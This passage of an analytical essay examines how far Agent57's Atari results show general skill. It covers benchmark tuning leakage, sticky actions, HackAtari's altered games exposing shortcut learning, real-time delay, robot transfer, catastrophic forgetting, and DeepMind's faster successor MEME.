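The same question applies to language models on a larger scale. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made their training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible. They altered one component at a time in a small transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, and measured how much computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. A change that halves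 the computation counts as a gain of 2×.

Most changes gave a gain of less than 2×. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older design called the LSTM with transformers, gave a predicted total of 21.7×. When the team combined the changes, they measured a gain of 7.9×. The changes partly substituted for one another, so multiplying the gains from single ablations would have overstated progress almost threefold.

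That still left most of the 22,000× unexplained, so the team compared the designs at different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9× at an easy accuracy target to 29× at a harder one. Extending that trend to 2023 training budgets, the team estimated a 352× gain from switching to an early style of transformer. Better rules for balancing a model's size against its training data multiplied that gain by 3.7, and all the other changes together multiplied it by only 2.6, for a total of about 3,360×. If every doubling counts equally, the switch to the transformer and the balancing rules accounted for 88% of the total.

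At the largest scale, these results favour Yudkowsky's view that progress comes from a few large insights over Hanson's view that it comes from many small ones, but the evidence is indirect. The biggest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent far more effort on scaling transformers than LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap. Counting the transformer as one change also helps the case for large insights, because it replaced a whole architecture at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says it has been conclusively shown that algorithmic progress is biased toward large scales, but this study's evidence is not that strong.

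If the pattern is right, small experiments can miss the most important ideas, which weakens the case for judging parts only on miniature games, even though they allow many runs. Training length matters for the same reason. In its first 5 billion frames, Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games, as many as Never Give Up did in total. An ablation that stopped there would have missed all six games where Agent57 passed the baseline later, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall* and *Skiing*.

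## Check how far the 57 games shaped the design

A part that raises Agent57's scores on the 57 games may solve a general problem or only suit these games. We have to look at what the developers knew about the games when they chose the parts and settings to judge which is true.

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) trusted Atari games as a test because the games are varied, interesting and made by outsiders, so experimenters can't design them to favour a particular method. Experimenters can still tune a method to the games, and Bellemare's team took a separate precaution against that.

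### Tuning games and test games

Testing a program on the data it was trained on is bad practice in machine learning. Bellemare and colleagues applied this rule to whole games. They chose their settings, including the discount factor, on five games: *Asterix*, *Beam Rider*, *Freeway*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*. They then ran the finished algorithms on the 50 games they had drawn at random. They wrote that, ideally, researchers would use the test games only once and not change the algorithm afterwards.

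Testing on games that weren't used for tuning exposed the weakness of DISCO, a method designed to detect objects on the screen and track their movement. On *Asterix*, a tuning game, DISCO scored 755 and the four other methods scored between 860 and 987. On *Zaxxon*, a test game, DISCO scored 70 and the others scored between 304 and 3,365. Judged on the tuning games alone, DISCO would have seemed only slightly worse than the other methods.

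Later researchers often dropped the precaution. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that some teams chose settings using the whole suite, and some tuned them separately for each game. It recommended going back to separate tuning and test games, because a method could overfit to such a small set. By then this was hard to do with the same games, because researchers who had read that DQN fails on *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, could no longer treat that game as unseen.

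Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues describe no held-out games for Agent57. Bellemare's team had found 123 games that met its conditions, so at least 66 were available outside the 57. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, estimated that training Agent57 once on all 57 games would cost $31,000 to $110,000 in rented computing, depending on the price plan. At that rate, one run on each of ten new games would have cost about $5,000 to $19,000. Each new game would also have needed code to read the score and detect when the game ended, which Bellemare's team considered fairly easy to write.

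### How a public suite leaks into a design

Developers can fit an agent to a set of games without writing code for any particular game. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens. Researchers copy the code and settings of earlier methods that scored well. The developers of those methods had presumably published only the best of the many versions they tried. Each new design therefore starts with choices that other people made by looking at test scores.

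Suppose a team tries 20 settings. Each one raises the score by one percentage point on a random half of all possible games and lowers it by one point on the other half, so none of them helps in general. The team keeps a setting whenever it raises the average score on the games it tests on.

| Games the team looks at | Expected gain on those games | Expected gain on new games |
| --- | --- | --- |
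| 57 | 1.1 points | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 0 |
| 1 | 10 points | 0 |

We should be most suspicious of settings that developers chose with only a few games in mind, because luck mostly evens out over 57 games but not over one.

The goal of beating the human on every game encourages such choices. When the best agents already beat the human on most games, only the few remaining games can raise the total. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wrote that it seemed natural to concentrate on the games where progress had been slowest.

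In practice, overfitting to public tests is often milder than this reasoning suggests. Dehghani and colleagues cite studies of popular datasets and competitions on the website Kaggle that found little of it, even after people had reused the same test data many times. But those test sets usually contain thousands of examples. In theory, test results stop being informative once researchers have evaluated far more models than there are test examples. Aitchison and colleagues collected Atari results for 116 algorithms, about twice the number of games. The comparison is loose, because a game reveals much more about an agent than one labelled picture does about an image classifier.

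### What DeepMind knew when it chose the settings

Several of Agent57's settings look like responses to particular games. DeepMind extended the range of discount factors to 0.9999 after Never Give Up failed on *Skiing* and *Solaris*. The team's tests of R2D2 showed that this value suited *Skiing* but was a poor fixed choice for the whole suite, though the paper doesn't make clear whether the team learned this before or after extending the range.

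Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues describe the longer memory window as "simply re-tuning" a setting from R2D2, and the biggest improvement was on *Solaris*. They also tried four lengths for the controller's record of past episodes and three rates of random choice, up to 12 combinations in all, but don't say which games they used to choose between them. Most of their ablations used the set of ten challenging games, so they tested the new parts largely on the problems those parts were meant to solve.

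All this shows that DeepMind could have fitted Agent57 to the suite, but not that the fitting made the agent worse elsewhere. The full suite offers a partial check, because the median score over all 57 games rose by more than half when DeepMind added the controller and its longer horizons to R2D2. R2D2 scores far below that median on nine of the ten challenging games, with or without the controller. Most of the rise must therefore have come from other games, so the controller was useful well beyond *Skiing*.

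The novelty parts have no such support, since R2D2 with the controller but without these parts outscores Agent57 on most games. Nearly all the evidence for the novelty parts comes from the few games with rare rewards that motivated them.

### Who wrote the menu?

DeepMind's best defence is that it used the same settings for all 57 games, which is much stricter than tuning each game separately, and let the agent choose how much to explore and how far to look ahead. DeepMind also avoided two common shortcuts. It gave the agent all 18 joystick actions in every game, although many games use fewer, and it didn't end an episode when the agent lost a life. Machado and colleagues advise against ending episodes this way, partly because it gives the agent game-specific information.

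A critic can reply that the agent only chooses from a set of 32 policies designed by people who knew the games. The set does suit Atari, since its longest horizon, 10,000 actions, covers more than a third of the longest game that DeepMind's time limit allowed.

The menu also has no policy that combines strong curiosity with a horizon longer than 333 actions. That is reasonable when the novelty bonus arrives at nearly every step. But a task might require an agent to explore according to a plan that takes an hour, and Agent57 has no policy for that.

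Still, a menu of values gives the agent much less information about the games than a value chosen for each one. The agent had to find out from its scores that *Skiing* needs a long horizon and *Hero* a short one. DeepMind supplied a range that it had reason to believe was wide enough.

Agent57's designers could have answered the critic more fully by choosing the menu of discount factors without looking at the games. For example, a list of horizons that starts at one action and doubles each time passes a million after only 21 entries. Agent57 might have learned more slowly with such a list, because its controller would spend many episodes trying useless horizons. If it had still beaten the human on *Skiing*, the objection to the range of discount factors would be mostly answered.

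Go-Explore, an exploration method from 2019, is an example of more direct tailoring. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to promising ones and explores from there. It therefore has to decide when two screens show the same situation. One version uses the character's position, the room and the keys it holds, so its developers had to choose which facts matter in *Montezuma's Revenge* and write code to extract them. Another version only shrinks and simplifies the picture. This requires much less knowledge of the game, but it still relies on Atari's graphics being simple enough that a tiny picture preserves most of what matters.

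Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues group Go-Explore with methods that use handcrafted features, domain-specific knowledge or privileged pre-training to "side-step the exploration problem". Agent57 learns its features by the same procedure in every game, so it is clearly the more general design on this point. The developers' knowledge of Atari affected the range of Agent57's settings, while in the first version of Go-Explore it determined what the agent could detect.

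### Games that repeat exactly

A design can also exploit the predictability of Atari games. The original console had no source of randomness, and each game in the Arcade Learning Environment starts in the same state. An agent that makes the same moves at the same moments gets the same result, so it could score well by memorising a sequence of moves without looking at the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute. It records every sequence of moves it has tried, repeats the best one and occasionally tries a random change to find a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

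Machado's team then introduced "sticky actions". At every frame, there is a 25% chance that the console repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They trained the Brute and DQN with and without this change, for 50 million frames each time.

| Game | Brute | Brute with sticky actions | DQN | DQN with sticky actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
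| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beats DQN on *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* when the games repeat exactly, but not with sticky actions. DQN's scores barely change between the two settings, so it evidently learned to respond to what was happening on the screen.

DeepMind left sticky actions off for Agent57. It varied the start of each game with up to 30 idle steps, but Machado and colleagues warn that methods like the Brute still do well despite this. Agent57 was also set to act at random 1% of the time during evaluation, or about 270 times in a 30-minute game, which is enough to ruin any memorised sequence. Agent57 therefore probably didn't succeed by pure memorisation. We don't know how much its scores would fall with sticky actions, and its lead of about one percentage point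 on *Skiing* leaves little room for a drop.

The time limit can also affect which skills a game rewards. According to Aitchison and colleagues, Go-Explore's developers allowed 400,000 frames per game, or nearly two hours, while most others allowed 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes. In the shooting game *Demon Attack*, a player with little time has to take risks to score quickly, while a player with more time does better by staying alive. An agent tuned under one limit may have learned habits that work poorly under the other.

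### Fewer than 57 separate tests

Success on 57 games is less impressive if many of the games test the same thing. Aitchison's team collected published scores for 62 algorithms and searched for the five games that best predicted an algorithm's median score over the whole suite. They found *Battle Zone*, *Double Dunk*, *Name This Game*, *Phoenix* and *Q\*bert*. A weighted combination of an algorithm's scores on these games usually came within about 10% of its true median. For Agent57, it gave an estimate of 1,817%, while the true median in the team's data was 1,975%.

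Ten games were enough to explain 80% of the variation in scores across the suite. The two most closely related were *Alien* and *Ms. Pacman*, which have nearly the same rules and differ mainly in their graphics. Luck evens out less across overlapping games like these than it would across 57 unrelated ones, so the risk of tuning is greater than the first row of the earlier table suggests.

These correlations depend on the algorithms as well as the games. Some algorithms trained hundreds of times longer than others, and longer training tends to raise scores on almost every game. This alone would make scores correlate across games, even if the games required different skills.

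Scores on the five games are poor predictors of scores on games where exploration is hard. Algorithms that did well on *Alien*, *Frostbite*, *Ms. Pacman* and *River Raid* even tended to do worse on *Skiing*, with correlations of about −0.5. Aitchison and colleagues point out that an agent can easily learn to race downhill and ignore the gates, which is better than many alternatives but far from the best. DeepMind was therefore right to treat the hard games as separate problems. But that left only a few games of each kind, so a component designed for late rewards could be tested on little more than *Skiing* and *Solaris*.

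Atari-5 seems to conflict with *The Benchmark Lottery*, which found that the choice of tasks can easily change the winner. Dehghani and colleagues compared seven algorithms trained on recorded play from 46 Atari games. The ranking on a single game had an average correlation of only 0.49 with the ranking by overall median. Ignoring ties, one game put a pair of algorithms in the same order as the median about three times in four. In a language test with eight tasks, the 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) also warns that modest changes in the tasks can change the winner when researchers compare many models.

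Both findings can be true, because it is easier to tell apart algorithms whose medians range from very low to about 2,000% than to rank close competitors. Atari-5 reversed the order of two close competitors when Aitchison's team tried it on a new paper. Its games were carefully chosen, and random choices of tasks can do much worse. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that random subsets usually preserved rankings reasonably well, but in the worst case the correlation with the full ranking was −0.19. Tasks of middling difficulty were more reliable, presumably because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails don't separate the agents.

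A subset that is good for ranking agents can therefore be bad for checking DeepMind's claim, which depends on the games that most agents fail. Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing those games individually, tuning on three other games (*Assault*, *Ms. Pacman* and *Yars' Revenge*), and keeping the five in the subset for the final evaluation. This would restore some of the original separation between tuning and evaluation games, though other researchers have already used all eight for years.

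### From Atari games to general ability

Even a fair result on Atari wouldn't show how far it applies beyond those games. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, call this a problem of construct validity, meaning how well a test represents the ability researchers claim to measure. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to show everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. In their view, adding more tasks doesn't make a benchmark general, just as adding more rooms wouldn't let the museum show everything.

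Raji and colleagues mainly discuss ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, and say little about games. GLUE's creators asked colleagues to suggest tasks and dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing. Raji and colleagues object that nobody chose the tasks to represent a theory of what understanding language involves.

The Atari benchmark is better in one respect. Its games were drawn at random, so results on them support a claim about similar games for that console, provided nobody tuned the method to the sample. But the draw was from a list that required each game to have its own Wikipedia page, and no theory connects that list to the range of abilities that make up intelligence. The evidence therefore supports DeepMind's narrower claim about Atari much better than its broader claim about intelligence.

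Raji and colleagues also worry that a famous benchmark can steer a whole field. They cite chess, which led AI researchers in the 1960s to focus on searching deep trees of moves and neglect other problems. Yet Sutton counts search among the most important methods in AI. A narrow benchmark can distort research and still lead to an idea that works elsewhere, so we can't judge how useful a part of Agent57 is only from why DeepMind added it.

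### What the suite can and cannot measure

The suite can measure:

- **Whether one learning procedure can master many known games.** The games differ in their rules and goals but share the same screen and controls, so developers can run the same procedure on all of them.
- **Whether an agent can cope with rare or late rewards.** Agents without a suitable method make little or no progress on *Pitfall* and do badly on *Skiing*, so success there is informative.
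- **Whether a part helps under fixed conditions.** A laboratory can train two versions on the same games with the same amount of play and change only that part.
- **How much practice an agent needs.** The software counts every frame, so researchers can compare how quickly two agents reach the same score.

The suite cannot measure:

- **How well a method works on tasks that played no part in its design.** All 57 games are public, and researchers have been choosing methods by their scores on them for years.
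- **Whether skill at one game carries over to another.** Developers usually train a new agent from scratch for each game and test it on that game alone.
- **How an agent handles an unpredictable world.** Without sticky actions, the same moves always lead to the same result.
- **Whether an agent can plan over days or weeks.** Under the usual rules, a game ends after 30 minutes at most.
- **How intelligent an agent is in general.** The games come from one console with 18 possible actions, and nobody chose them to cover the abilities that intelligence requires.

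## Change the games and see whether the skill survives

Researchers can't make the 57 public games unfamiliar again, but they can alter them, as Legg and Hutter imagined doing with the rules of chess. The test is easy to run on Atari. Researchers train an agent on the ordinary game, then have it play an altered version without learning any further.

### Why an easier game is a better test

Making a game easier is a clearer test of the agent's skill than making it harder. If people do as well as before or better on the easier game, and the agent does much worse, difficulty can't be the cause. When a harder game lowers the agent's score, the cause is less clear. Suppose the ball in *Pong* is sped up, and people's scores fall from 100 to 60 while the agent's falls from 100 to 40. The agent might have learned something that only works at the old speed, or it might play *Pong* properly and find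 the fast game hard, as people do.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, compared people and agents this way. Their software, HackAtari, changes a game by overwriting some of the values in the console's memory while the game is running. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, which hold values such as the positions of objects and the number of lives. The game draws its next picture from the new values, so HackAtari can stop a car by writing the same position into memory at every frame. The joystick works as before, and most of the screen can look the same.

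*HackAtari* (2024) introduced the first version, which had 50 variations on 16 games. The 2025 version has more than 200 variations. Delfosse's team trained agents on the original games for a standard 200 million frames, about 39 days of nonstop play, and then tested them on the variations.

On the project page, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) give an example from *Freeway*, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Trained agents fail to cross even when no cars are moving.

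### Following the opponent's paddle in *Pong*

In *Pong*, an agent and a computer opponent move paddles up and down to return a ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. The agent can therefore play well by copying the opponent's position without watching the ball. The paddle is also larger than the ball, which may make it easier for a neural network to detect.

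In HackAtari's easier version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. A player who watches the ball can play the same way and win more points. Agents that had learned to follow the opponent's paddle moved to the wrong height and missed.

This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a system relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer in training. *An Open Model for Real-Time Video Game Playing* (2026) repeats an example from driving. A program trained to imitate drivers may learn to brake when the brake light is on, because the light is on whenever the recorded drivers brake. It would predict those drivers' actions well but drive badly by itself, because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

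More practice on ordinary *Pong* wouldn't necessarily remove the shortcut. As long as the opponent follows the ball, the agent can score nearly as well by tracking the opponent as by tracking the ball, so training does little to favor the ball. A high score therefore can't show which one the agent is tracking.

*Pong* is a particularly clear case because the right strategy for the original game also works in the easier one. Other simplifications may require a new strategy, where people have an advantage because they bring outside knowledge. A person knows that a road without traffic is safe, but an agent that has only seen moving cars doesn't, so its failure on that road may come from a lack of relevant experience as well as from a shortcut.

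### How people and agents did on 15 games

Delfosse's team tested whether its variations were easier by asking people to play them. The team kept data from 128 of the 160 people who completed the study, although the paper also gives the number of participants as 134. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games and lower in *Bank Heist* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. In those two, an agent's lower score might only mean that the new version was harder.

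The agents did much worse. IMPALA, a DeepMind algorithm that learns from many copies of a game at once, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games. People improved on at least eight of those ten, even if *Bank Heist* and *Ms. Pac-Man* were both among them. The *Pong* shortcut affected some agents more than others, though. IMPALA's score there fell only from 9 to 6.

IMPALA also stayed above the human level on average over the variations. This is possible because agents start far ahead of people in some games. An agent that scores 1,000% of the human level and loses 60% of its score still has 400%. An average can hide failures here too, as it did for MuZero, but the result makes the paper's title look too strong. IMPALA often still played better than people, but it lacked their ability to keep or improve their performance when the game got easier.

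Whether this counts against IMPALA's intelligence depends on the definition. If intelligence means doing "sufficiently well" on many tasks, an agent at 400% still qualifies on that game. Chollet's definition gives more weight to the drop, because the altered games differ only slightly from the training games and IMPALA's skill often failed to carry over.

The human study was small, with only eight or nine players per game if each of the 128 people played one of the 15 games. People could also adjust as they played, while the agents couldn't learn from their mistakes. The team chose the changes itself, so we can't infer from the ten large losses how often an arbitrary change would break an agent. But the losses do show that an agent can score high on the original game even when its skill is very fragile.

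### What this suggests about Agent57

Delfosse and colleagues didn't test Agent57. It scores close to the maximum on ordinary *Pong*, but we can't tell from any agent's score alone what the agent is watching.

None of Agent57's parts was added to address shortcuts. Its meta-controller might help a little, because it could switch to another of the 32 policies after a few bad episodes, even if the networks stopped learning. But all 32 policies use the same two networks, so if those networks estimate a position's value from the opponent's paddle, every policy will probably have the same problem.

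Curiosity might help in some games, because an agent that looks for unusual situations will see more cases in which a shortcut fails. But it would find few such cases in *Pong*, because the opponent nearly always follows the ball.

HackAtari tests trained players, while DeepMind's best case for Agent57 is about the algorithm that trains them. If a *Pong* player failed against the lazy opponent, that would be evidence against calling it a general agent, but the same algorithm could still learn the new version if DeepMind trained it on that version.

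### Whether the agent should get to practise

Retraining on the altered game is therefore a fairer test of the algorithm, but the result depends on how much practice the agent gets. With another 200 million frames, most algorithms could probably learn the version with the lazy opponent from scratch, which would show only that they can learn one more Atari game. A more useful experiment would measure how much practice a trained agent and an untrained one each need to learn the new version.

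Suppose an untrained agent needs 200 million frames to reach the human level there.

| Practice the trained player needs | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| 2 million frames | Nearly everything it learned is still useful |
| 200 million frames | Its earlier training saved no practice |
| 300 million frames | Its earlier training gets in the way |

The first result would largely answer the objection about shortcuts. The agent would have learned the wrong cue, but it would also have learned enough about the game to correct itself quickly. A person who had relied on the opponent's paddle would probably notice the problem after missing a few balls, so 2 million frames, or about nine hours of play, would still be slow by human standards.

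Changed games can also test particular parts of Agent57. John Carmack, the programmer behind *Doom* and *Quake*, points out in Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) that researchers can make any game a hard exploration game by withholding the points until the player loses a life or the game ends. This would be a good test of Agent57's novelty parts, which only three games in the original suite clearly needed. If Agent57, with its settings unchanged, beat R2D2 with the controller on most of the 57 games with delayed points, the novelty parts would look much less like patches for those three.

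### Games that don't wait for the player

Carmack now works on reinforcement learning at his company, Keen Technologies, where Rich Sutton is a colleague. He objects to treating Atari like a board game. In most experiments, the game pauses until the agent chooses an action, then carries it out immediately. In the physical world, things keep moving while the agent thinks.

This creates two problems. The first is speed, because an agent can't act faster than its network makes decisions. Carmack reports that good versions of the classic algorithms can make 15 decisions a second, the rate Agent57 uses, on consumer hardware, but that some newer agents designed to learn from less play are far too slow. The second is delay. People take more than 160 milliseconds on average, or about ten Atari frames, to react to something on a screen.

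According to Keen Technologies, most classic algorithms that don't plan with a model of the game cope fairly well with added delay, though they get worse faster on *Breakout* than on *Ms. Pac-Man*. Many newer high-scoring algorithms fail because they predict what happens next assuming that each action takes effect immediately. Agent57 belongs to the first group and MuZero plans with a learned model, so a delay might hurt MuZero more, but their published scores don't show how large the difference would be.

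Developers could repair most of the damage by telling the algorithm how long the delay is. Carmack thinks this avoids the real problem. It would be a narrow patch, because it would work for one known delay and might fail if the delay changed.

Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, also treat speed and delay as separate problems. Mila's *Real-time Reinforcement Learning* summarises two papers from 2025, one on each problem. The solution to the speed problem, staggered inference, runs several copies of the decision process at once. For example, if a network needs 100 milliseconds to choose an action and a frame lasts about 17, six copies started one frame apart can supply an action for every frame. Each action is still based on a picture 100 milliseconds old, so the delay remains.

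### The same game on a different robot

Keen Technologies went on to build a robot that plays Atari with a real joystick, described in *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026). A camera films a small screen, a computer chooses an action, and three motors move the joystick and press the button. The robot takes about 165 milliseconds to respond, not counting the time its network needs to choose an action.

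The learning algorithm is much simpler than Agent57. It takes a random action about once in 64 choices, uses a fixed discount factor of 0.99 and has no curiosity bonus or meta-controller. With one group of settings, it improved at all six games the team tried, including *Pong*, *Seaquest* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, in five and a half hours of play on each. None of the six is a hard exploration game like *Pitfall*, and improving at a game did not necessarily mean mastering it. In *Pong*, the robot lost more points than it won over the whole period, although that total includes its earliest play.

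The team then moved the trained players to a second robot of the same design, with another joystick of the same model. Their performance fell on all six games. In *Pong*, the paddle moved toward the ball but kept narrowly missing it, apparently because the timing was slightly different.

This result supports the HackAtari finding with a much smaller change. The rules and the game on screen were the same, but the skill was partly fitted to one machine. The cause was different, since the *Pong* player on the robot was evidently trying to move to the right place. A player can learn what to watch and still depend on timing details that its developers never meant to be part of the task.

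Javed and colleagues also let the players keep learning on the second robot in two games, *Pong* and *Kangaroo*. Their performance improved, which suggests that at least some of the loss was temporary. Two or three runs per game are too few to show how reliably an agent recovers. Still, the result supports testing both a frozen player and one that can keep learning, because testing only frozen players would not have revealed the recovery.

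### Learning one game after another

Retraining also raises the question of whether the agent can still play the original game afterward. A person can learn *Pong*, spend a month on other games and still play *Pong*. DeepMind avoided this question by training a new Agent57 player for every game.

According to Carmack, when today's agents return to an old game after learning others, they start at nearly the level of random play. They relearn the game faster than they did the first time, so they have retained something, but he considers the loss unacceptable. This loss, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, happens because all the games share one network. Each training update changes the network's weights slightly, and billions of updates for other games can destroy what it learned about the first.

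Carmack proposes a benchmark in which an agent learns a series of games, goes through the series several times, and is scored on its play throughout the last round. Suppose that in the last round, one agent starts every game at 0% and climbs steadily to 100%, while another remembers the games and plays at 100% from the start. Both have final scores of 100%, but the first averages 50% over the round and the second averages 100%. Agent57's published results include only final scores.

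Carmack also wants the benchmark to withhold the name of the game. An agent given a label for each game could keep separate weights for each one and never forget anything, but it would not have to recognise what situation it is in. He sees no real difference between switching games and reaching a new level of the same game, where nobody gives the player a label.

Several papers from 2026 study parts of this problem:

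- *ARROW* (2026) includes an experiment with six varied Atari games in which the agent goes through the series twice. One of the agents it compares forgot little, but had also learned little, which is why a low rate of forgetting means nothing without a measure of skill.
- *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses different playing modes of *Space Invaders* and *Freeway*, so its tasks are closer to HackAtari's variations than to separate games. Its method, FAME, beat the alternatives in these tests. Two of those alternatives can't forget at all, because they store the weights from earlier tasks.
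- *ASH* (2026) reports that an agent that had learned *Pokémon Emerald* could start again from the beginning and progress faster than it had the first time. The test covered six hours of play and four attempts. It shows that the agent remembered the early part of a long game, but not that it could learn a second game without losing the first.

### One system for many games

A single network that plays many games would address MIT Technology Review's complaint about Agent57. Carmack says researchers have already shown a single agent learning many games in parallel. This is easier than learning them in sequence, because the network keeps practising every game and is less likely to forget them.

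Such a network may not learn the next game any faster. Carmack cites Gato, a DeepMind system that uses one network for many different tasks, as an example of negative transfer, where learning a new game was harder after it had learned others than it would have been from scratch. A person who has mastered dozens of games can usually learn another quickly. An agent with negative transfer has the breadth of a general agent but lacks the efficiency that Chollet looks for.

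Shortcuts can also survive in a system that learns from many games. *An Open Model for Real-Time Video Game Playing* found that the model's error on test data fell in a regular way as training data grew. That isn't enough to establish good play, as the brake-light example shows. If the test recordings contain the same shortcut as the training recordings, a model that relies on it will predict the players' actions accurately and still fail when it plays. The researchers therefore also tried to measure whether their models responded to the causes of an action, using an exact measure in a simple invented task and an approximate one for the real models.

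Language models could in principle play a game without training on it, since they can read its instructions and reason about what is on the screen. Carmack chose not to work on them because he thinks they can "know everything without learning anything", but he is less sure that they won't replace traditional reinforcement learning. He proposes testing whether a language model can carefully learn to perform well in an environment absent from its training data. He would consider even a very inefficient success important.

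The familiar Atari games are a poor choice for that test because people have been writing about them online for decades. A model that plays *Pong* well may be using what it has read, which Chollet would count as prior knowledge. HackAtari's variations would be somewhat better, especially unpublished ones. But knowing to watch the ball would still help against the lazy opponent. A stronger test would change the rules so that the usual advice is wrong, then measure how much the model has to play before it discovers this.

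## Follow the parts after the record

Agent57 played 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, before it passed the human baseline on the last of its 57 games. DeepMind could give it that much practice because hundreds of copies of a game can run at once, but nobody could do the same for a robot. If Agent57's basic ideas made so much practice necessary, other researchers would have good reason to drop them, but if the parts built around those ideas were responsible, researchers could replace those parts and keep the ideas.

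Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues at DeepMind looked for what slowed Agent57's learning and built a successor called MEME, which they described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). MEME passed the human baseline in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play.

The 200 in the title comes from comparing each agent's slowest game. Across individual games, the speedup averaged 63 times, with a median of 35, and ranged from 9 times on *Road Runner* to 721 times on *Skiing*, which MEME learned in about 108 million frames. *Private Eye*, *Pitfall* and *Montezuma's Revenge* were among the last games it passed. MEME reduced computation less than it reduced play, because it has a deeper network and trains more often on each piece of experience. Even 390 million frames is about 900 times the human tester's two hours of practice.

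### What DeepMind changed

Agent57 takes the estimate for the next situation from a target network, an older copy of itself that it refreshes only occasionally. This keeps the learning target steady but slows learning, because when the agent finds a rare reward, the effect can spread back to earlier moves only as fast as the agent refreshes the copy.

MEME takes the estimate from the current network, which is faster but less stable. The team therefore added a trust region, a limit on how far the current estimate may move from the older copy's. Suppose the older copy's estimate for a move is 10, the current network's is 13, and the limit is 2. MEME ignores an update that would raise the current estimate toward 15, but accepts one that would lower it toward 9. The limit depends on the usual size of the errors, so it works for both large and small scores.

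Agent57 also wasted experience, because each stretch of a game trained only the one of its 32 policies that had played it. MEME trains every policy on every stretch, although the policy that played it gets more than half the weight. Policies with different horizons and novelty weights have values of very different sizes, so the policies with the largest errors could dominate training. To prevent this, MEME divides each policy's errors by their usual size.

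The deeper network comes from NFNet, an image-recognition design that doesn't need normalisation layers. Deep networks often use these layers to rescale their internal signals, but the team found that several common kinds made its agent worse.

The last of the four main changes is policy distillation. When two moves have nearly equal values, a tiny update can reverse their order, so the agent's preferred move keeps switching. MEME has an extra output that learns to imitate the preferred moves. Because this output learns gradually, it gives the agent a steadier policy.

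The team also replaced Retrace, the rule that stops the agent from learning from exploratory moves, after finding that it discarded too much useful experience. The new rule, Soft Watkins Q(λ), lets the agent learn from what follows a move if that move's value is within about 1% of the best one's. For example, if the best move is worth 100, the agent can still learn from what happened after a move worth 99.5.

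| Part | Agent57 | MEME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty reward | Episodic bonus, raised up to five times by lifelong novelty | Almost the same |
| Family of policies | 32, with novelty weights up to 0.3 | 16, with novelty weights up to 0.1 |
| Highest discount factor | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| Meta-controller | One for each actor | One for all actors, with a different formula |
| Estimates in the target | From an older copy of the network | From the current network |
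| Rule for exploratory moves | Retrace | Soft Watkins Q(λ) |
| Values for score and novelty | Two separate networks | One network with two outputs |

The lower discount factor of 0.9997 was enough for *Skiing*, so the exact value of 0.9999 was not essential. At the lower value, the agent looks ahead less than four minutes instead of eleven, but a reward one minute away still keeps 76% of its value.

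### What the ablations showed

Kapturowski and colleagues removed MEME's new parts one at a time on eight games. They measured the area under each learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns earlier or reaches a higher score.

The score fell most when the team returned to using the older copy of the network and removed the trust region. Soft Watkins Q(λ) helped especially in games with rare or late rewards. Training all the policies together made learning more efficient in most games. Dividing the errors by their usual size helped less, and the team suspected that the trust region already had much of the same effect.

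Separate networks for score and novelty had made a large difference in Agent57. MEME learns more stably, so it does not need them. It shares most of one network between the two values, and the results were similar when the team merged even the outputs.

The ablations are much less informative about the parts that MEME inherited. The team kept the novelty reward, the family of policies and the meta-controller while it tested its own additions, so we can't tell whether each was still necessary. The team did find that the controller's settings seemed to matter little in practice, and guessed that this was because every policy now learned from all the experience, whichever policy the controller picked.

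MEME's results also address some doubts about the original record. A repeat of Agent57's experiment might have given only 55 or 56 wins. Kapturowski's team repeatedly drew three of MEME's six runs per game and recalculated the number of wins. The 95% interval was 57 to 57. MEME also passed all 57 baselines with sticky actions, which make the console randomly repeat the previous move, though this took 505 million frames.

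Sticky actions lowered MEME's mean score from 4,087% to 3,463%. The team thinks this is because sticky actions mislabel some of the training data. MEME's curiosity relies on features it learns by predicting its own actions, and with sticky actions the console sometimes executes a different action from the one the agent recorded. This is a limit of the idea, and it would also apply to a machine that doesn't always respond correctly to its controls.

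### More patches or a sound core

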